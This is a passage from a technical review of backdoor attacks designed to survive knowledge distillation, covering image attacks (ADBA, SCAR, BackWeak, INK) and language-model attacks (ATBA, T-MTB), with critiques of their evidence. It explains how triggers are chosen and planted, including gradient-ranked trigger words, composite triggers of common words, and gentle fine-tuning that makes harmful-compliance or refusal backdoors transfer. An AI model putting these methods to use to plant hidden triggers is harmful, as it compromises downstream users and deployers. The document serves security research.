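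Chen and colleagues suggest that the student loses part of what protects the teacher. To support this, they assume that the student's knowledge is the teacher's minus one component, and prove a theorem that the student then has no more information about the triggered outputs than the teacher. The theorem follows almost directly from the assumption, and it does not establish that the missing component is the one that protects the teacher.

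The white-patch result in the table suggests a simpler explanation. SCAR achieved nothing when the trigger was an ordinary patch. Its usual trigger works without any backdoor, because Chen and colleagues optimise it before the bilevel training begins to send images to the target class in both a clean teacher and a clean student.

### BackWeak: a weak trigger and gentle fine-tuning

Wang and Zhao built BackWeak to test whether a trigger with almost no effect on a clean model could still produce a backdoor that transfers. They call a trigger weak if applying it to a clean model raises the share of images assigned to the target class by at most a small margin, typically 10 percentage points.

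In BackWeak, the attacker first trains a clean teacher, then searches for a faint pattern that nudges its predictions towards the target class. Whenever the pattern starts to succeed too often on the clean teacher, the search stops strengthening it. The attacker then fine-tunes the teacher to associate the pattern with the target, at a hundredth of the original learning rate. The method needs no shadow student and no simulated distillation. Wang and Zhao also split each dataset in half between the attacker and the user, so the two share no images.

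On CIFAR-10 they combined three teacher architectures, three student architectures and three kinds of distillation (matching logits, features, or relations between outputs). Of the 27 students, 23 followed the trigger on at least 89% of images. The other four, all ShuffleNet-V2 students distilled on features or relations, followed it on 54% to 65%. With a ResNet-34 teacher on ImageNet-50, the nine students followed it on 70% to 99%. Unlike SCAR's teacher, the teacher here has an active backdoor, with success rates close to 100%.

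### Testing the trigger on models without a backdoor

Networks trained on similar data develop similar weaknesses, so a universal adversarial perturbation often misleads models of many architectures, even when no one has tampered with them. An attacker who uses such a perturbation as a trigger can therefore get a high success rate on a student that did not inherit a backdoor from its teacher.

For claims about transfer, the best benign model to use as a control is a student with the same architecture and distillation data but a clean teacher. Any success the trigger has on that student can't have been inherited from a backdoored teacher. Wang and Zhao ran this control on BackWeak and on their version of ADBA. The figures below are percentages for a ResNet-34 teacher and a MobileNet-V2 student trained by logit distillation. The first four columns of figures are attack success rates.

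| Attack | Dataset | Clean teacher | Tampered teacher | Clean teacher's student | Tampered teacher's student | Accuracy, clean teacher's student | Accuracy, tampered teacher's student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADBA | CIFAR-10 | 94.4 | 97.6 | 95.6 | 91.6 | 90.3 | 80.3 |
| ADBA | ImageNet-50 | 1.2 | 90.1 | 0.8 | 62.0 | 76.3 | 52.0 |
| BackWeak | CIFAR-10 | 4.9 | 100.0 | 3.7 | 97.5 | 90.3 | 89.8 |
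| BackWeak | ImageNet-50 | 5.8 | 99.9 | 2.5 | 81.4 | 76.3 | 75.7 |

On CIFAR-10, ADBA's trigger worked slightly better on the student of a clean teacher than on the student of a tampered one, so the trigger's 91.6% success rate on the tampered teacher's student can be explained without a backdoor.

ADBA passes the control on ImageNet-50, but it fails another part of the definition of a backdoor, which requires the model to stay accurate on clean inputs. Wang and Zhao also measured how much the trigger raised the share of images assigned to the target class, a figure close to the conditional gap. For this student, the increase was 17.8 points and the attack success rate was 62%. These figures imply that the student assigned about 45% of clean images to the target class, where only 2% belong. Its teacher assigned about 73% of them to that class. Most of this student's apparent attack success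 therefore comes from a general bias towards the target class.

These results come from a reimplementation by researchers proposing a rival attack. They also limited ADBA's trigger to about a third of the strength of the faintest trigger Ge and colleagues had tested, which may be why it damaged the ImageNet-50 models so badly. The weaker trigger is less likely to explain the CIFAR-10 result, since a stronger one would probably mislead clean models at least as often.

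Wang and Zhao then penalised ADBA's trigger more heavily. At the highest penalty, the trigger had no effect on a clean teacher, and only 7% to 19% of triggered images fooled the students. They take this as proof that ADBA depends on an adversarial trigger. But only 8.1% of triggered images fooled the tampered teacher at that setting, so the attack had failed before distillation began. The experiment therefore shows that ADBA struggles to plant a backdoor with a weak trigger, but it could not test whether such a backdoor would transfer.

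The evidence against SCAR is less direct. The full attack requires so much computation that Wang and Zhao tested a simplified version without the shadow student. This version optimises the trigger on clean models, as SCAR does, then trains the teacher to ignore it. They varied how far the trigger could change each pixel, on a scale of 0 to 255, and measured the effect on CIFAR-10.

| Largest pixel change | Gain for target class in clean teacher (points) | Attack success in masked teacher (%) | Attack success in student (%) |
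|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 14.4 | 1.3 | 4.5 |
| 16 | 69.7 | 1.4 | 32.5 |
| 24 | 88.0 | 1.5 | 61.2 |
| 32 | 89.8 | 1.5 | 87.1 |

The gain for the target class cannot exceed about 90 points, because a tenth of the images already belong to it. At the two strongest settings, the trigger therefore misled the clean teacher on nearly every image. When Wang and Zhao substituted BackWeak's weak trigger, the attack success rates on the students fell to about 2%. They conclude that SCAR hides a universal perturbation in the teacher without planting a backdoor in the student. In this interpretation, the teacher learns to resist the perturbation, but the student does not.

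The students do seem to have learned some of the resistance, though. At a pixel change of 24, the trigger worked on almost every image in the clean teacher, but on only 61% in the masked teacher's student. This comparison is rough because the two networks have different architectures. One possible role for SCAR's bilevel training is to stop the resistance from passing to the student. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, adding the shadow student raised the trigger's success rate from 83% to nearly 100% on MobileNet-V2 and from 31% to 86% on EfficientViT. Such an increase could come from blocking the resistance, from a real backdoor, or from both.

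Applying SCAR's own trigger to students distilled from a clean teacher would do much to settle the matter. Chen and colleagues report attack success rates of exactly 0% for all "benign" teachers and students, but they don't state which trigger they applied. The zeros are also hard to interpret as measurements, because a student with 86.9% accuracy would misclassify about 1.5% of images into the target class even without a trigger.

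In an appendix, the SCAR paper comes close to this criticism itself, comparing the trigger to a targeted universal adversarial perturbation and suggesting that any accurate model trained on similar data is probably vulnerable to it. One result weakly suggests an effect beyond this general vulnerability. When SCAR used WaNet's image-warping trigger, the attack succeeded on 10% to 21% of images in the student models, whereas Liu and colleagues found 3% or less for ordinary WaNet attacks. However, the two papers used different models, and this test also lacked a benign-model control.

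BackWeak's claim of transfer is therefore the best supported of the four. Its trigger works on most images in a tampered teacher's student but does almost nothing in a clean teacher's student. Wang and Zhao also replaced the optimised pattern with a plain white 5×5-pixel patch. The patch raised the target class by 0.6 points in a clean teacher, yet succeeded on 75%, 87% and 91% of images in MobileNet-V2 students trained on logits, features and relations, respectively. They did not test whether other faint patterns or patches activate the same backdoor, so its selectivity is unknown. They did not run the control on INK, but there is less reason to suspect it because higher contrast has no obvious connection with one particular class.

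The remedy for a student that misclassifies triggered images depends on whether the cause is an inherited backdoor or a universal perturbation. A user can avoid an inherited backdoor by choosing a trustworthy teacher, but a universal perturbation would mislead the student whichever teacher the user chose. Wang and Zhao argue that attackers still have reason to prefer real backdoors, because a simple patch can survive changes of lighting and angle in the physical world, and it is very hard to craft a perturbation that does so across many architectures.

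### Why a small learning rate might matter

BackWeak's patch transferred even though patches had mostly failed in earlier experiments on normal data, so the way the attacker plants the backdoor must matter. Wang and Zhao argue that ordinary backdoors fail to transfer because of large learning rates. They suppose that small updates force the network to adjust features it already uses for the normal task. The network's probabilities on clean images would then carry a trace of the backdoor, which a student could copy.

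They tested this by changing only the learning rate of the fine-tuning on CIFAR-10. The figures are percentages.

| Learning rate, relative to original training | Teacher, attack success | Teacher, accuracy | Student on logits, attack success | Student on features, attack success | Student on relations, attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 100.0 | 91.2 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 4.3 |
| One tenth | 100.0 | 89.5 | 33.5 | 13.4 | 7.9 |
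| One hundredth | 99.9 | 87.2 | 97.4 | 98.7 | 98.5 |

The three teachers look almost equally compromised, but their students range from practically clean to almost fully backdoored. The learning rate affects transfer. The teacher's accuracy also falls as transfer rises, as one would expect if the backdoor interferes with the normal task.

The best evidence that the teacher's probabilities carry a trace of the backdoor comes from varying the user's distillation settings. Wang and Zhao kept the teacher fixed and raised the temperature, which makes small differences between the teacher's probabilities easier for the student to learn. The student's attack success was 21% at a temperature of 1 and 96% at 3. Attack success also rose with the weight of the teacher's term in the loss, from 19% at a weight of 0.1 to 86% at 0.3 and 99.5% at 0.9. The student trained only on clean images, so whatever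 it learned about the trigger came from the teacher's outputs on them.

The trace must also be subtle. BackWeak's main CIFAR-10 teacher classified about 11% of clean images as the target class, by the same calculation that revealed ADBA's bias. The correct share is 10%, so the teacher's top predictions were barely skewed, and the trace is probably in the smaller probabilities it gave to other classes.

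These experiments don't establish that the backdoor and the normal task share features, as the hypothesis holds. Wang and Zhao did not compare the teacher's full probabilities on clean images before and after fine-tuning, or remove the supposed trace to see whether transfer stopped. Alternatively, fine-tuning at a high learning rate may make the teacher more confident on clean images, which would shrink all its smaller probabilities and weaken any signal they carry, whether or not the two tasks are separate.

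During fine-tuning, Wang and Zhao randomly flip and crop the trigger so that the teacher doesn't memorise one exact pattern. Without this step, attack success in the logit-distilled student on ImageNet-50 fell from 73% to 28%. This suggests that a broadly learned association transfers better than a narrow one. The result fits the hypothesis but doesn't confirm it, because a broad association could transfer better whether or not it shares features with the normal task.

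### Transfer through internal features

Feature distillation also lets an attacker pass a backdoor to the student through the teacher's internal activations. Jinyin Chen and colleagues designed an attack for this case in *Like Teacher, Like Pupil* (2024). According to Chen, Li and colleagues, the attack encodes the backdoor in the activations of particular layers, and the student learns to reproduce those activations.

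In BackWeak, the attacker freezes the teacher's final classification layer during fine-tuning, which forces the backdoor into the features beneath it. The attack doesn't target any one kind of distillation, but with a ResNet-34 teacher on CIFAR-10, freezing the layer raised attack success in feature-distilled students from 93.7% to 98.7%. On ImageNet-50, attack success was 92% to 99% in feature-distilled students and 70% to 81% in logit-distilled ones, even though feature distillation gives students richer information.

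SCAR shows no such advantage for feature distillation. Its success rates on the ImageNet subset were 53% to 74% with feature distillation and 54% to 82% with logit distillation, although the attacker had simulated only logit distillation. Chen, Li and colleagues think the attack may succeed with methods the attacker never simulated because the trigger works across models with similar knowledge. A universal perturbation would also be expected to succeed with those methods, since its effect doesn't need to be transferred through distillation.

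## Language-model backdoors designed to survive distillation

An attacker cannot adjust a text trigger as finely as an image trigger, because words are discrete. ADBA and SCAR tune their image triggers by changing each pixel slightly. For text, ATBA searches for trigger words that still work on a shadow student, and T-MTB builds its trigger from words that are already common in distillation data.

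T-MTB provides good evidence that a language model can inherit a backdoor through ordinary prompts, for at least one of its two target behaviours. ATBA's evidence is much weaker because its triggers probably also mislead models that never had a backdoored teacher.

### ATBA: searching for words with a shadow student

In *Transferring Backdoors between Large Language Models by Knowledge Distillation*, Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2024) applied ADBA's shadow student to text classification. In their scenario, an attacker publishes a backdoored teacher together with a clean dataset. A user distils the teacher on that dataset into a smaller model of the same general type and uses it, for example, to classify reviews as positive or negative. The attacker wants the student to classify any negative review containing the trigger as positive.

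A language model represents each word as an embedding, which is a list of numbers. Gradients show how to shift those numbers to make the target class more likely, but the shifted list almost never corresponds to a real word. ATBA therefore uses the gradient only to rank possible replacements. If $e_w$ is the embedding of the current trigger word and $L$ is the shadow student's loss for the target class, the best replacement is estimated as

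$$\arg\min_{w'}\ (e_{w'}-e_w)^{\top}\,\nabla_{e_w}L.$$

Suppose each embedding has two numbers, the current word is at (1, 0), and the gradient is (0.5, −1). Switching to a word at (0, 1) would change the loss by about $-1\times0.5+1\times(-1)=-1.5$, and switching to one at (2, 1) would change it by about $-0.5$, so the first word looks better. This estimate can be poor because real words lie far apart, so the search keeps several high-ranking candidates and compares their actual effect on the shadow student.

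The attacker first narrows the choice to words that occur only in examples of the target class. Cheng and colleagues then discard the words most obviously connected to the target, such as "good" in a sentiment task, because a defender might notice them. They also discard words whose internal representations are too close to the other classes.

The attacker then trains the teacher and shadow student together, adjusting the trigger during training. The teacher trains on clean and triggered examples, while the shadow student distils from the teacher on clean examples only. If the trigger works on fewer than 80% of examples in the shadow student, the attacker adds a word to it. If it works on more than 90%, the attacker removes a word to make the trigger less conspicuous.

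Cheng and colleagues tested three families of models (BERT, GPT-2 and OPT) on five tasks: sentiment in film reviews, sentiment in product reviews, offensive language, false claims about Covid, and news topics. All three families can classify text, but only GPT-2 and OPT can also generate it. The table gives attack success rates in per cent for three students per family on each task.

| Teacher | Students | Teacher, range | Students, average | Students, range |
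|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Large (340 million parameters) | 12 to 110 million | 100 | 83 | 62–99 |
| GPT2-XL (1.5 billion) | 350 to 774 million | 99.8–100 | 81 | 62–100 |
| OPT (6.7 billion) | 350 million to 2.7 billion | 98–100 | 84 | 60–100 |

The paper's headline claim of more than 80% transfer holds on average and for 29 of the 45 individual students. Ordinary triggers did far worse. On product reviews, the attack success of rare words and fixed sentences fell from 100% in the teacher to below 20% in the students.

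### Words that already point to the target class

ATBA's candidate words are misleading even before anyone plants a backdoor. If a word occurs only in positive reviews, a classifier trained on those reviews is likely to treat it as a sign of a positive review. The user in this scenario distils on the attacker's dataset, so the student can learn this association from the correct labels alone.

As one would expect from this, the words chosen for film reviews include "soothing". When Cheng and colleagues skipped the initial selection for product reviews, the search produced a longer trigger that included "marvelous". They also had a language model turn the trigger words into fluent sentences, which raised attack success above 80% in eight of nine students. At least one of those sentences was enthusiastic, and a classifier isn't clearly wrong to rate a review as more positive when such a sentence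 is added.

Cheng and colleagues also adapted their search method from *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019), which looked for words that mislead models without backdoors. Wang and Zhao make the same complaint about image attacks that use shadow students.

Cheng and colleagues mention in passing that ATBA's trigger remains active "even when the teacher model is clean". They present this as a strength, but it means that a high success rate in a student is not evidence of an inherited backdoor. Evaluating ATBA therefore requires the benign-model control, which applies the triggers to students of a clean teacher.

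Their sensitivity test gives a rough idea of how much of the effect needs no teacher. They varied the weight of the teacher's term on product reviews, including a weight of zero, which they describe as no distillation. DistilBERT's attack success ranged from 50% to 90%, and no setting did worse than the one without distillation, which suggests that this student was already at about 50%. For a GPT-2 student, the range was 85% to 100%, and most settings, but apparently not all, exceeded the result without distillation. If that range covers every setting, the GPT-2 student was at 85% or higher without a teacher. (These inferences rely on the paper's description of the weight, and its loss formula uses the same symbol the other way round.)

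DistilBERT's attack success rose with the teacher's influence, so part of the effect may come from the teacher's backdoor. But a clean teacher's probabilities might also strengthen the link between the trigger words and the target class. Until someone runs the comparison with a clean teacher, ATBA is better evidence that attackers can find misleading words than that backdoors transfer from one language model to another.

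### T-MTB: a trigger divided into common words

De Muri and colleagues followed their test of six existing attacks with a composite trigger called T-MTB (Transferable Multi-Token Backdoor). They published the experiments in October 2025, and their version for an ICLR 2026 workshop adds a study of failed transfers and possible defences. Unlike Cheng and colleagues, they worked with models that generate whole answers.

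A rare trigger gives the student little to learn from, but a common one makes the teacher's backdoor easier to detect. T-MTB addresses both problems by combining several words that are individually common but rarely occur together. The main experiments used three words. Those chosen for Alpaca, a dataset of 52,000 examples, occur 4,585, 5,425 and 3,792 times, but only 128 examples contain all three.

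De Muri and colleagues plant the backdoor by inserting the trigger words at random positions in prompts and pairing those prompts with the target behaviour. They also train the teacher on ordinary prompts with normal answers, and remove any ordinary prompt that contains a trigger word to sharpen the contrast between the two kinds of prompt. The teacher is therefore never trained to give a normal answer to a prompt containing a single trigger word, which probably makes it easier for single words to affect its probabilities.

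A student could learn a three-word trigger from prompts that each contain only one of the words, as a calculation with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose the target behaviour is answering in French, the odds of the teacher starting an ordinary answer in French are 1 to 10,000, and each trigger word multiplies those odds by 20. With one trigger word in the prompt, the probability is about 0.2%, so a user who reads the teacher's answers will hardly ever see any French. With all three, the odds are multiplied by 8,000 and the probability is about 44%. A student that matches the teacher's probabilities can learn the effect of each word separately, then respond to a combination it has never seen.

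De Muri and colleagues propose a mechanism of this general kind. But they do not report the teacher's probabilities on prompts with a single trigger word, and real effects may not multiply so neatly.

### Guessing the user's dataset

The main teacher was Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and the student was Llama 3.2 with 3 billion. De Muri and colleagues distilled on four datasets: Alpaca (general instructions), ShareGPT (real conversations with ChatGPT), CodeAlpaca (programming) and OpenMathInstruct-2 (mathematics). The attacker aimed to make the student either comply with harmful requests or answer in French.

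All the students in the next table received a backdoor designed for Alpaca. The second column adds up the occurrences of the three words, so it is an upper limit on the share of examples containing any of them. Figures are percentages, except the gaps, which are in percentage points.

| Model | Examples with a trigger word, at most | Harmful, false triggers | Harmful, attack success | Harmful, gap | French, false triggers | French, attack success | French, gap |
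|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | – | 3.1 | 99.0 | 95.9 | 4.4 | 92.1 | 87.7 |
| Student, Alpaca | 27 | 1.9 | 23.9 | 22.0 | 1.9 | 62.8 | 60.9 |
| Student, ShareGPT | 11 | 2.2 | 7.8 | 5.6 | 3.5 | 13.4 | 9.9 |
| Student, CodeAlpaca | 33 | 2.3 | 8.9 | 6.6 | 1.9 | 50.2 | 48.3 |
| Student, OpenMathInstruct-2 | 9 | 15.8 | 24.0 | 8.2 | 0.2 | 10.6 | 10.4 |

The French results are strong evidence that students inherit the backdoor. Students of a clean teacher almost never answered in French, and three everyday English words would not normally cause a model to do so. Examples containing the full trigger cannot explain the result on CodeAlpaca, because only three of its 20,000 examples contain all three words. The gap is also much larger on the two datasets where the words are more common, as expected from the design.

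De Muri and colleagues say that the harmful behaviour also transferred in almost all cases to datasets the attacker had not anticipated, but their results support only a weak version of this claim. On ShareGPT and CodeAlpaca, the backdoored teacher's students gave harmful answers to 7.8% and 8.9% of triggered requests, while students of a clean teacher did so for 9% of requests without a trigger. The backdoored teacher's students were unusually safe without the trigger, possibly because the attacker's fine-tuning data included many refusals, and the trigger did little more than remove this extra safety. On mathematics, the rate was 24.0% with the trigger, compared with 20% for a clean teacher's student without one.

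French was supposed to be a demanding target, because French words barely occur in the English distillation data. But a student trained on the teacher's probabilities receives a probability for every French token at every position, whether or not the teacher writes any French. A leaning towards French can also show up in the answer to any prompt, which a leaning towards harmful compliance may not. (Mansurov and colleagues found that a similar composite trigger transferred through a teacher's probabilities, but hardly at all through its text.)

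An attacker can also try to anticipate several datasets at once. In the harmful task, adding trigger words for ShareGPT and then CodeAlpaca raised attack success on ShareGPT from 7.8% to 37.7% and then 59.9%. On Alpaca, attack success fell from 23.9% to 13.8%, then rose to 16.9%. The gains are hard to interpret because De Muri and colleagues test with every word in the pool, so the number of trigger words at test time also grew, from three to six and then nine.

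Some combinations failed. When the attacker anticipated all four datasets in the French task, the attack success rate was only 0.8% after distillation on mathematics, and it fell from 62.8% to 12.9% after distillation on Alpaca.

These rates also partly reflect selection. De Muri and colleagues tried several rules for choosing trigger words and, to measure the worst case, used the rule that worked best in the student for each dataset and task. A real attacker could make the same choice by training trial students, but would have to guess the user's setup fairly well.

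### Loss of safety training is a different problem

De Muri and colleagues repeated the Alpaca experiment with three other pairs of models. They distilled Qwen2.5 7B into Qwen2.5 3B, Llama 2 7B into another Llama 2 7B, and Llama 2 into Mistral 7B. All the teachers followed the trigger at least 82.9% of the time. The table uses the same units as before.

| Target | Teacher and student | Teacher, gap | Student, false triggers | Student, attack success | Student, gap |
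|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | Qwen2.5 to Qwen2.5 | 94.1 | 45.3 | 63.3 | 18.0 |
| Harmful answers | Llama 2 to Llama 2 | 93.2 | 5.1 | 25.3 | 20.2 |
| Harmful answers | Llama 2 to Mistral | 94.1 | 21.1 | 20.7 | −0.4 |
| French answers | Qwen2.5 to Qwen2.5 | 80.1 | 1.7 | 49.7 | 48.0 |
| French answers | Llama 2 to Llama 2 | 85.7 | 1.9 | 62.8 | 60.9 |
| French answers | Llama 2 to Mistral | 85.7 | 3.3 | 68.6 | 65.3 |

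The Qwen student had by far the highest attack success rate in the harmful task, but it complied with 45.3% of harmful requests even without the trigger. The trigger therefore added only 18 points, slightly less than it added for Llama 2. The trigger made no difference in the Mistral student, so there is no sign of conditional transfer. The same teacher and student showed a 65-point gap in the French task, so a general inability of Mistral to learn from Llama 2 doesn't explain the harmful backdoor's failure.

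(The paper gives the same French figures, 1.9% and 62.8%, for the Llama 2 student and the main Llama 3 student. Repeat runs with Llama 3 produced similar values, but the Llama 2 entry could be a copying error. The Qwen and Mistral results would support transfer even without it.)

De Muri and colleagues acknowledge that the Qwen and Mistral students had become unsafe even without the trigger. One possible cause, unrelated to backdoors, is that further training on harmless data can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), which supplied their 300 harmful test requests, describes this problem. Another possible cause is that the students learned the teacher's readiness to comply but applied it to all requests instead of only triggered ones.

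Students distilled from clean Qwen and Llama 2 teachers would help separate these causes. If they also complied with about 45% and 21% of untriggered requests, distillation alone would be enough to explain the damage. De Muri and colleagues report this comparison for Llama 3, but not for the Qwen or Mistral students.

The distinction between a general loss of safety and an inherited backdoor matters to anyone deploying the student. An ordinary safety test would show that the Qwen student complies with almost half of harmful requests, and its owner could retrain or discard it. The Llama 2 student would look much safer in the same test, complying with 5.1% of requests, but the trigger raises that rate to 25.3%. If the problem is a general loss of safety, changing the teacher may not help, because a clean teacher could produce the same result. If the student has inherited a backdoor, more safety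 training on prompts without the trigger might improve the test results but leave the backdoor in place.

How the user trains the student can greatly change both figures. De Muri and colleagues distilled the Llama 3 student on Alpaca at four learning rates. The last column shows the student's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, in the harmful task.

| Learning rate | Harmful, false triggers | Harmful, attack success | Harmful, gap | French, gap | MMLU |
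|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000005 | 31.6 | 39.9 | 8.3 | 24.1 | 0.61 |
| 0.00002 (main experiments) | 2.0 | 23.9 | 21.9 | 62.1 | 0.60 |
| 0.00005 | 5.1 | 59.6 | 54.5 | 73.7 | 0.51 |
| 0.0001 | 18.0 | 78.9 | 60.9 | 74.1 | 0.38 |

Reducing the rate from its main value raises attack success in the harmful task from 23.9% to 39.9%, but the student also gives many more harmful answers without the trigger. The gap between harmful answers with and without the trigger shrinks from 22 points to 8, so the higher attack success is not evidence of stronger transfer.

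The attack survives all of the user's training choices, but the gap ranges from 8 to 61 points, so it is less stable than De Muri and colleagues suggest by calling the attack robust. Their main experiments used a setting at which transfer was fairly modest. Higher learning rates strengthened the backdoor but damaged the student's general ability. Low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights and uses fewer computing resources, largely avoided this damage. At its highest learning rate, it produced a gap of 44.5 points in the harmful task, with an MMLU score of 0.58.

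### How much do the common words explain?

The main evidence for T-MTB's mechanism is that transfer grew as De Muri and colleagues restored the Alpaca examples containing trigger words. In a second version, they first restored the 128 examples that happen to contain the full three-word trigger, then those with two of the words, and finally those with one. Most of the transfer came from the last group, probably because it was by far the largest.

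Both versions enlarge the dataset as they go, but De Muri and colleagues kept it the same when they compared trigger words. They tried words ranging from some of the most frequent in each dataset to words that never occur in it. Frequent words tended to transfer better, especially in the French task, but no selection rule was best for every dataset.

The number of words in a trigger seems to have an effect that frequency does not explain. In the harmful task, a single-word trigger transferred poorly, even when attacker and user both used Alpaca. If only frequency mattered, a common word should transfer well, because the full trigger would appear in thousands of prompts. Perhaps a teacher that learns to respond to one word also learns to respond only when the request is harmful, so its probabilities on harmless prompts hardly change. De Muri and colleagues did not test this explanation.

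### Comparison with the image designs

Image and text attacks draw on much the same ideas. The last column concerns the benign-model control, and its percentages are attack success rates.

| Design | Type of model | Shadow student | How clean data could carry the backdoor | Does the trigger work on a clean teacher's student? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADBA | Image classifier | Yes | Teacher's probabilities on ordinary images | Yes on CIFAR-10 (95.6%), no on ImageNet-50 (0.8%) |
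| INK | Image classifier | No | Photographs that naturally have high contrast | Not tested |
| SCAR | Image classifier | Yes | Teacher's probabilities on ordinary images | Probably, but no clear test |
| BackWeak | Image classifier | No | Teacher's probabilities on ordinary images | Hardly (2.5% to 3.7%) |
| ATBA | Text classifier | Yes | Teacher's probabilities, and trigger words in target-class examples | Yes, according to its authors |
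| T-MTB | Text generator | No | Prompts that contain one or two of the trigger words | No figure with the trigger, but very unlikely for French |

ADBA, SCAR and ATBA all use a shadow student to predict what will survive distillation, and in all three it is unclear whether the student inherits the backdoor from its teacher. The two are probably connected, because an attacker who keeps whichever trigger works best on the shadow student will favour triggers that exploit the task, and those work on almost any model. Chen and colleagues simulate distillation to adjust SCAR's teacher as well as to measure the result, but they too start from a trigger that misleads clean models. A shadow student could still help to plant a real backdoor if the attacker also rejected triggers that work on a student distilled from a clean teacher.

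T-MTB is more similar to INK. Both rely on features that the user's data already contains, so the attacker doesn't need to modify that data. INK, however, needs some clean photographs to contain the complete trigger, which risks exposing the teacher's backdoor. T-MTB needs the individual trigger words to be common but their full combination to be rare, so the words can occur in thousands of prompts while the teacher still answers normally.

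With INK, correct labels can also counteract the backdoor during distillation. In the T-MTB experiments, the teacher wrote the answers and supplied the probabilities the student had to match, so no independent answers corrected the teacher's bias.

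## What the student receives from the teacher: text, probabilities or live scoring

The students in the T-MTB experiments matched the teacher's probabilities at every position. A user who has only the teacher's text can't do this, which offers some protection. When the distillation prompts contain no trigger, backdoors have passed to students through probabilities but hardly at all through text. But when a small share of the prompts contains the trigger, text transmits the backdoor almost as well as probabilities do. On-policy distillation, in which the teacher scores the student's own responses, seems to transmit it better than either.

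### One teacher, four ways to distil it

Mansurov and colleagues kept each teacher fixed and varied what its students received. The teachers were Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-4B, trained to give the same refusal whenever a prompt contained the trigger. Each teacher's two students were a fresh copy of the model it came from and a smaller model of the same family.

The experiments used two sets of 3,000 prompts. One contained general questions from Dolly, an open collection of instructions, and the other contained requests to continue lists of random numbers. For each set, some students trained on the teacher's text and others on its probabilities for the 1,000 most likely tokens at each position. Nobody added a trigger to any of these prompts.

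The four triggers were a made-up word, two random five-digit numbers, and a composite trigger of three common words modelled on T-MTB. For the made-up word and the composite trigger, the table gives the percentage of triggered prompts that each student refused.

| Student | Trigger | Before distillation | Numbers, text | Numbers, probabilities | Dolly, text | Dolly, probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
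| Qwen3-1.7B | Rare word | 0.5 | 1.0 | 8.0 | 1.5 | 16.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Composite | 0.0 | 0.5 | 9.0 | 3.0 | 69.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Rare word | 0.0 | 1.0 | 6.5 | 0.0 | 11.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Composite | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.5 | 0.0 | 19.0 |
| Gemma-4B | Rare word | 4.0 | 3.5 | 10.5 | 2.5 | 41.5 |
| Gemma-4B | Composite | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 85.5 |
| Gemma-2B | Rare word | 2.5 | 1.5 | 5.5 | 1.0 | 17.0 |
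| Gemma-2B | Composite | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 56.5 |

Across all triggers, students and prompts, triggered refusal averaged 1.72% after sequence distillation and 20.47% after logit distillation. The models had averaged 2.19% before any distillation, so training on the teacher's text did not raise the rate. The student that refused 85.5% of triggered prompts refused only 4% of clean ones, so false triggers don't explain the high figures.

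Most of these figures come from a single training run, so the exact ranking of triggers and students could easily change. The difference between text and probabilities is less likely to change. On Dolly, the student trained on probabilities refused more triggered prompts than the one trained on text in all 16 combinations of student and trigger. On number sequences, it did so in 15, with one tie.

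The number sequences also give some support to the idea that a backdoor transfers through pieces of its trigger. The composite trigger of common words transferred best on Dolly but worst on number sequences, where it averaged 5% after logit distillation, compared with 15% and 12% for the two numeric triggers. However, much of the numeric triggers' advantage comes from one Gemma-4B student at 35%.

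It is less clear what the students learned to react to. Mansurov and colleagues inserted the triggers at random positions, which left many prompts ungrammatical. Some students replied that they didn't understand the question, especially with the composite trigger. Others named the inserted token and called it a typing error or invalid syntax. The students may have learned to refuse any prompt with something out of place. The same models answered these prompts before distillation, so the tendency did come from distillation, but the experiment had no control strings to test whether the students reacted only to the triggers. The backdoor tests also didn't include students distilled from a clean teacher.

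### What exact matching misses

Mansurov and colleagues first counted a response as a success only if it contained the teacher's refusal sentence word for word, which is a standard way to score backdoors. By that measure, every student in that table would score zero, including the one at 85.5%.

The students refused in their own words. Some gave a generic apology, others denied having the capability, and some treated a harmless request, such as one for a sales forecast, as a safety problem. The percentages above come from GPT-4o-mini, which classified each response by whether it explicitly declined the request. Its refusal rates for the teachers, which do repeat the sentence exactly, were within one percentage point of those from exact matching. Its labels matched human labels on 98% of 50 sampled responses.

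The students' probabilities help explain the zeros. Mansurov and colleagues measured how likely each student was to produce the fixed sentence after a triggered prompt. For Gemma-4B, the typical probability per token was about 4% before distillation and 56% after logit distillation on Dolly. At 56% per token, a twenty-token sentence has a probability of about 1 in 100,000, so the student is very unlikely to reproduce it exactly even though it now leans strongly towards refusing.

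The same measurement complicates the claim that text transmits nothing. After sequence distillation on Dolly, the Gemma-4B student gave the sentence a probability of about 25% per token, six times its starting value. The trigger may have little to do with this increase, because the backdoored Gemma teacher gave the sentence about 61% per token even after clean prompts. Its text could therefore have taught the student to favour that wording in general. Comparing the student's probabilities on triggered and clean prompts would settle this, but Mansurov and colleagues report only the triggered ones.

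A strict count can therefore make a backdoored student look clean. The same risk applies to the strict count that Sumit and colleagues used, including for their students trained only on text.

### Why a rare trigger transferred this time

De Muri and colleagues found that six existing backdoors left almost no trace after distillation on clean prompts. One of the six used the same made-up word as Mansurov and colleagues. The Llama 2 student in that test gave harmful answers to 0.7% of triggered requests, while the Gemma-4B student refused 41.5% of triggered prompts.

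De Muri and colleagues matched the teacher's logits in the earlier test, although Mansurov and colleagues describe it as sequence distillation. Something other than sequence distillation must therefore explain the conflict.

The strength of the teacher's backdoor could partly explain the difference, since the Llama 2 teacher responded to the made-up trigger word on only 23.3% of requests and the Gemma teacher on all of them. But it can't fully explain it, because the much stronger RLHF-p teacher didn't pass on its rare trigger either.

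The target behaviour probably matters more. A slight tendency to refuse can appear after any ordinary question, as T-MTB's tendency towards French could, but a tendency to comply with harmful requests has far fewer chances to appear. Every safety-trained student has also already learned to refuse.

The two studies also scored responses differently, which widened the gap between their results. De Muri and colleagues had a judge rate each response from 1 to 5 and counted only those above 4, so they would have missed a student that had become partly compliant. Mansurov and colleagues counted any explicit refusal, whatever its wording. If they had kept exact matching, they too would have reported that rare triggers don't transfer.

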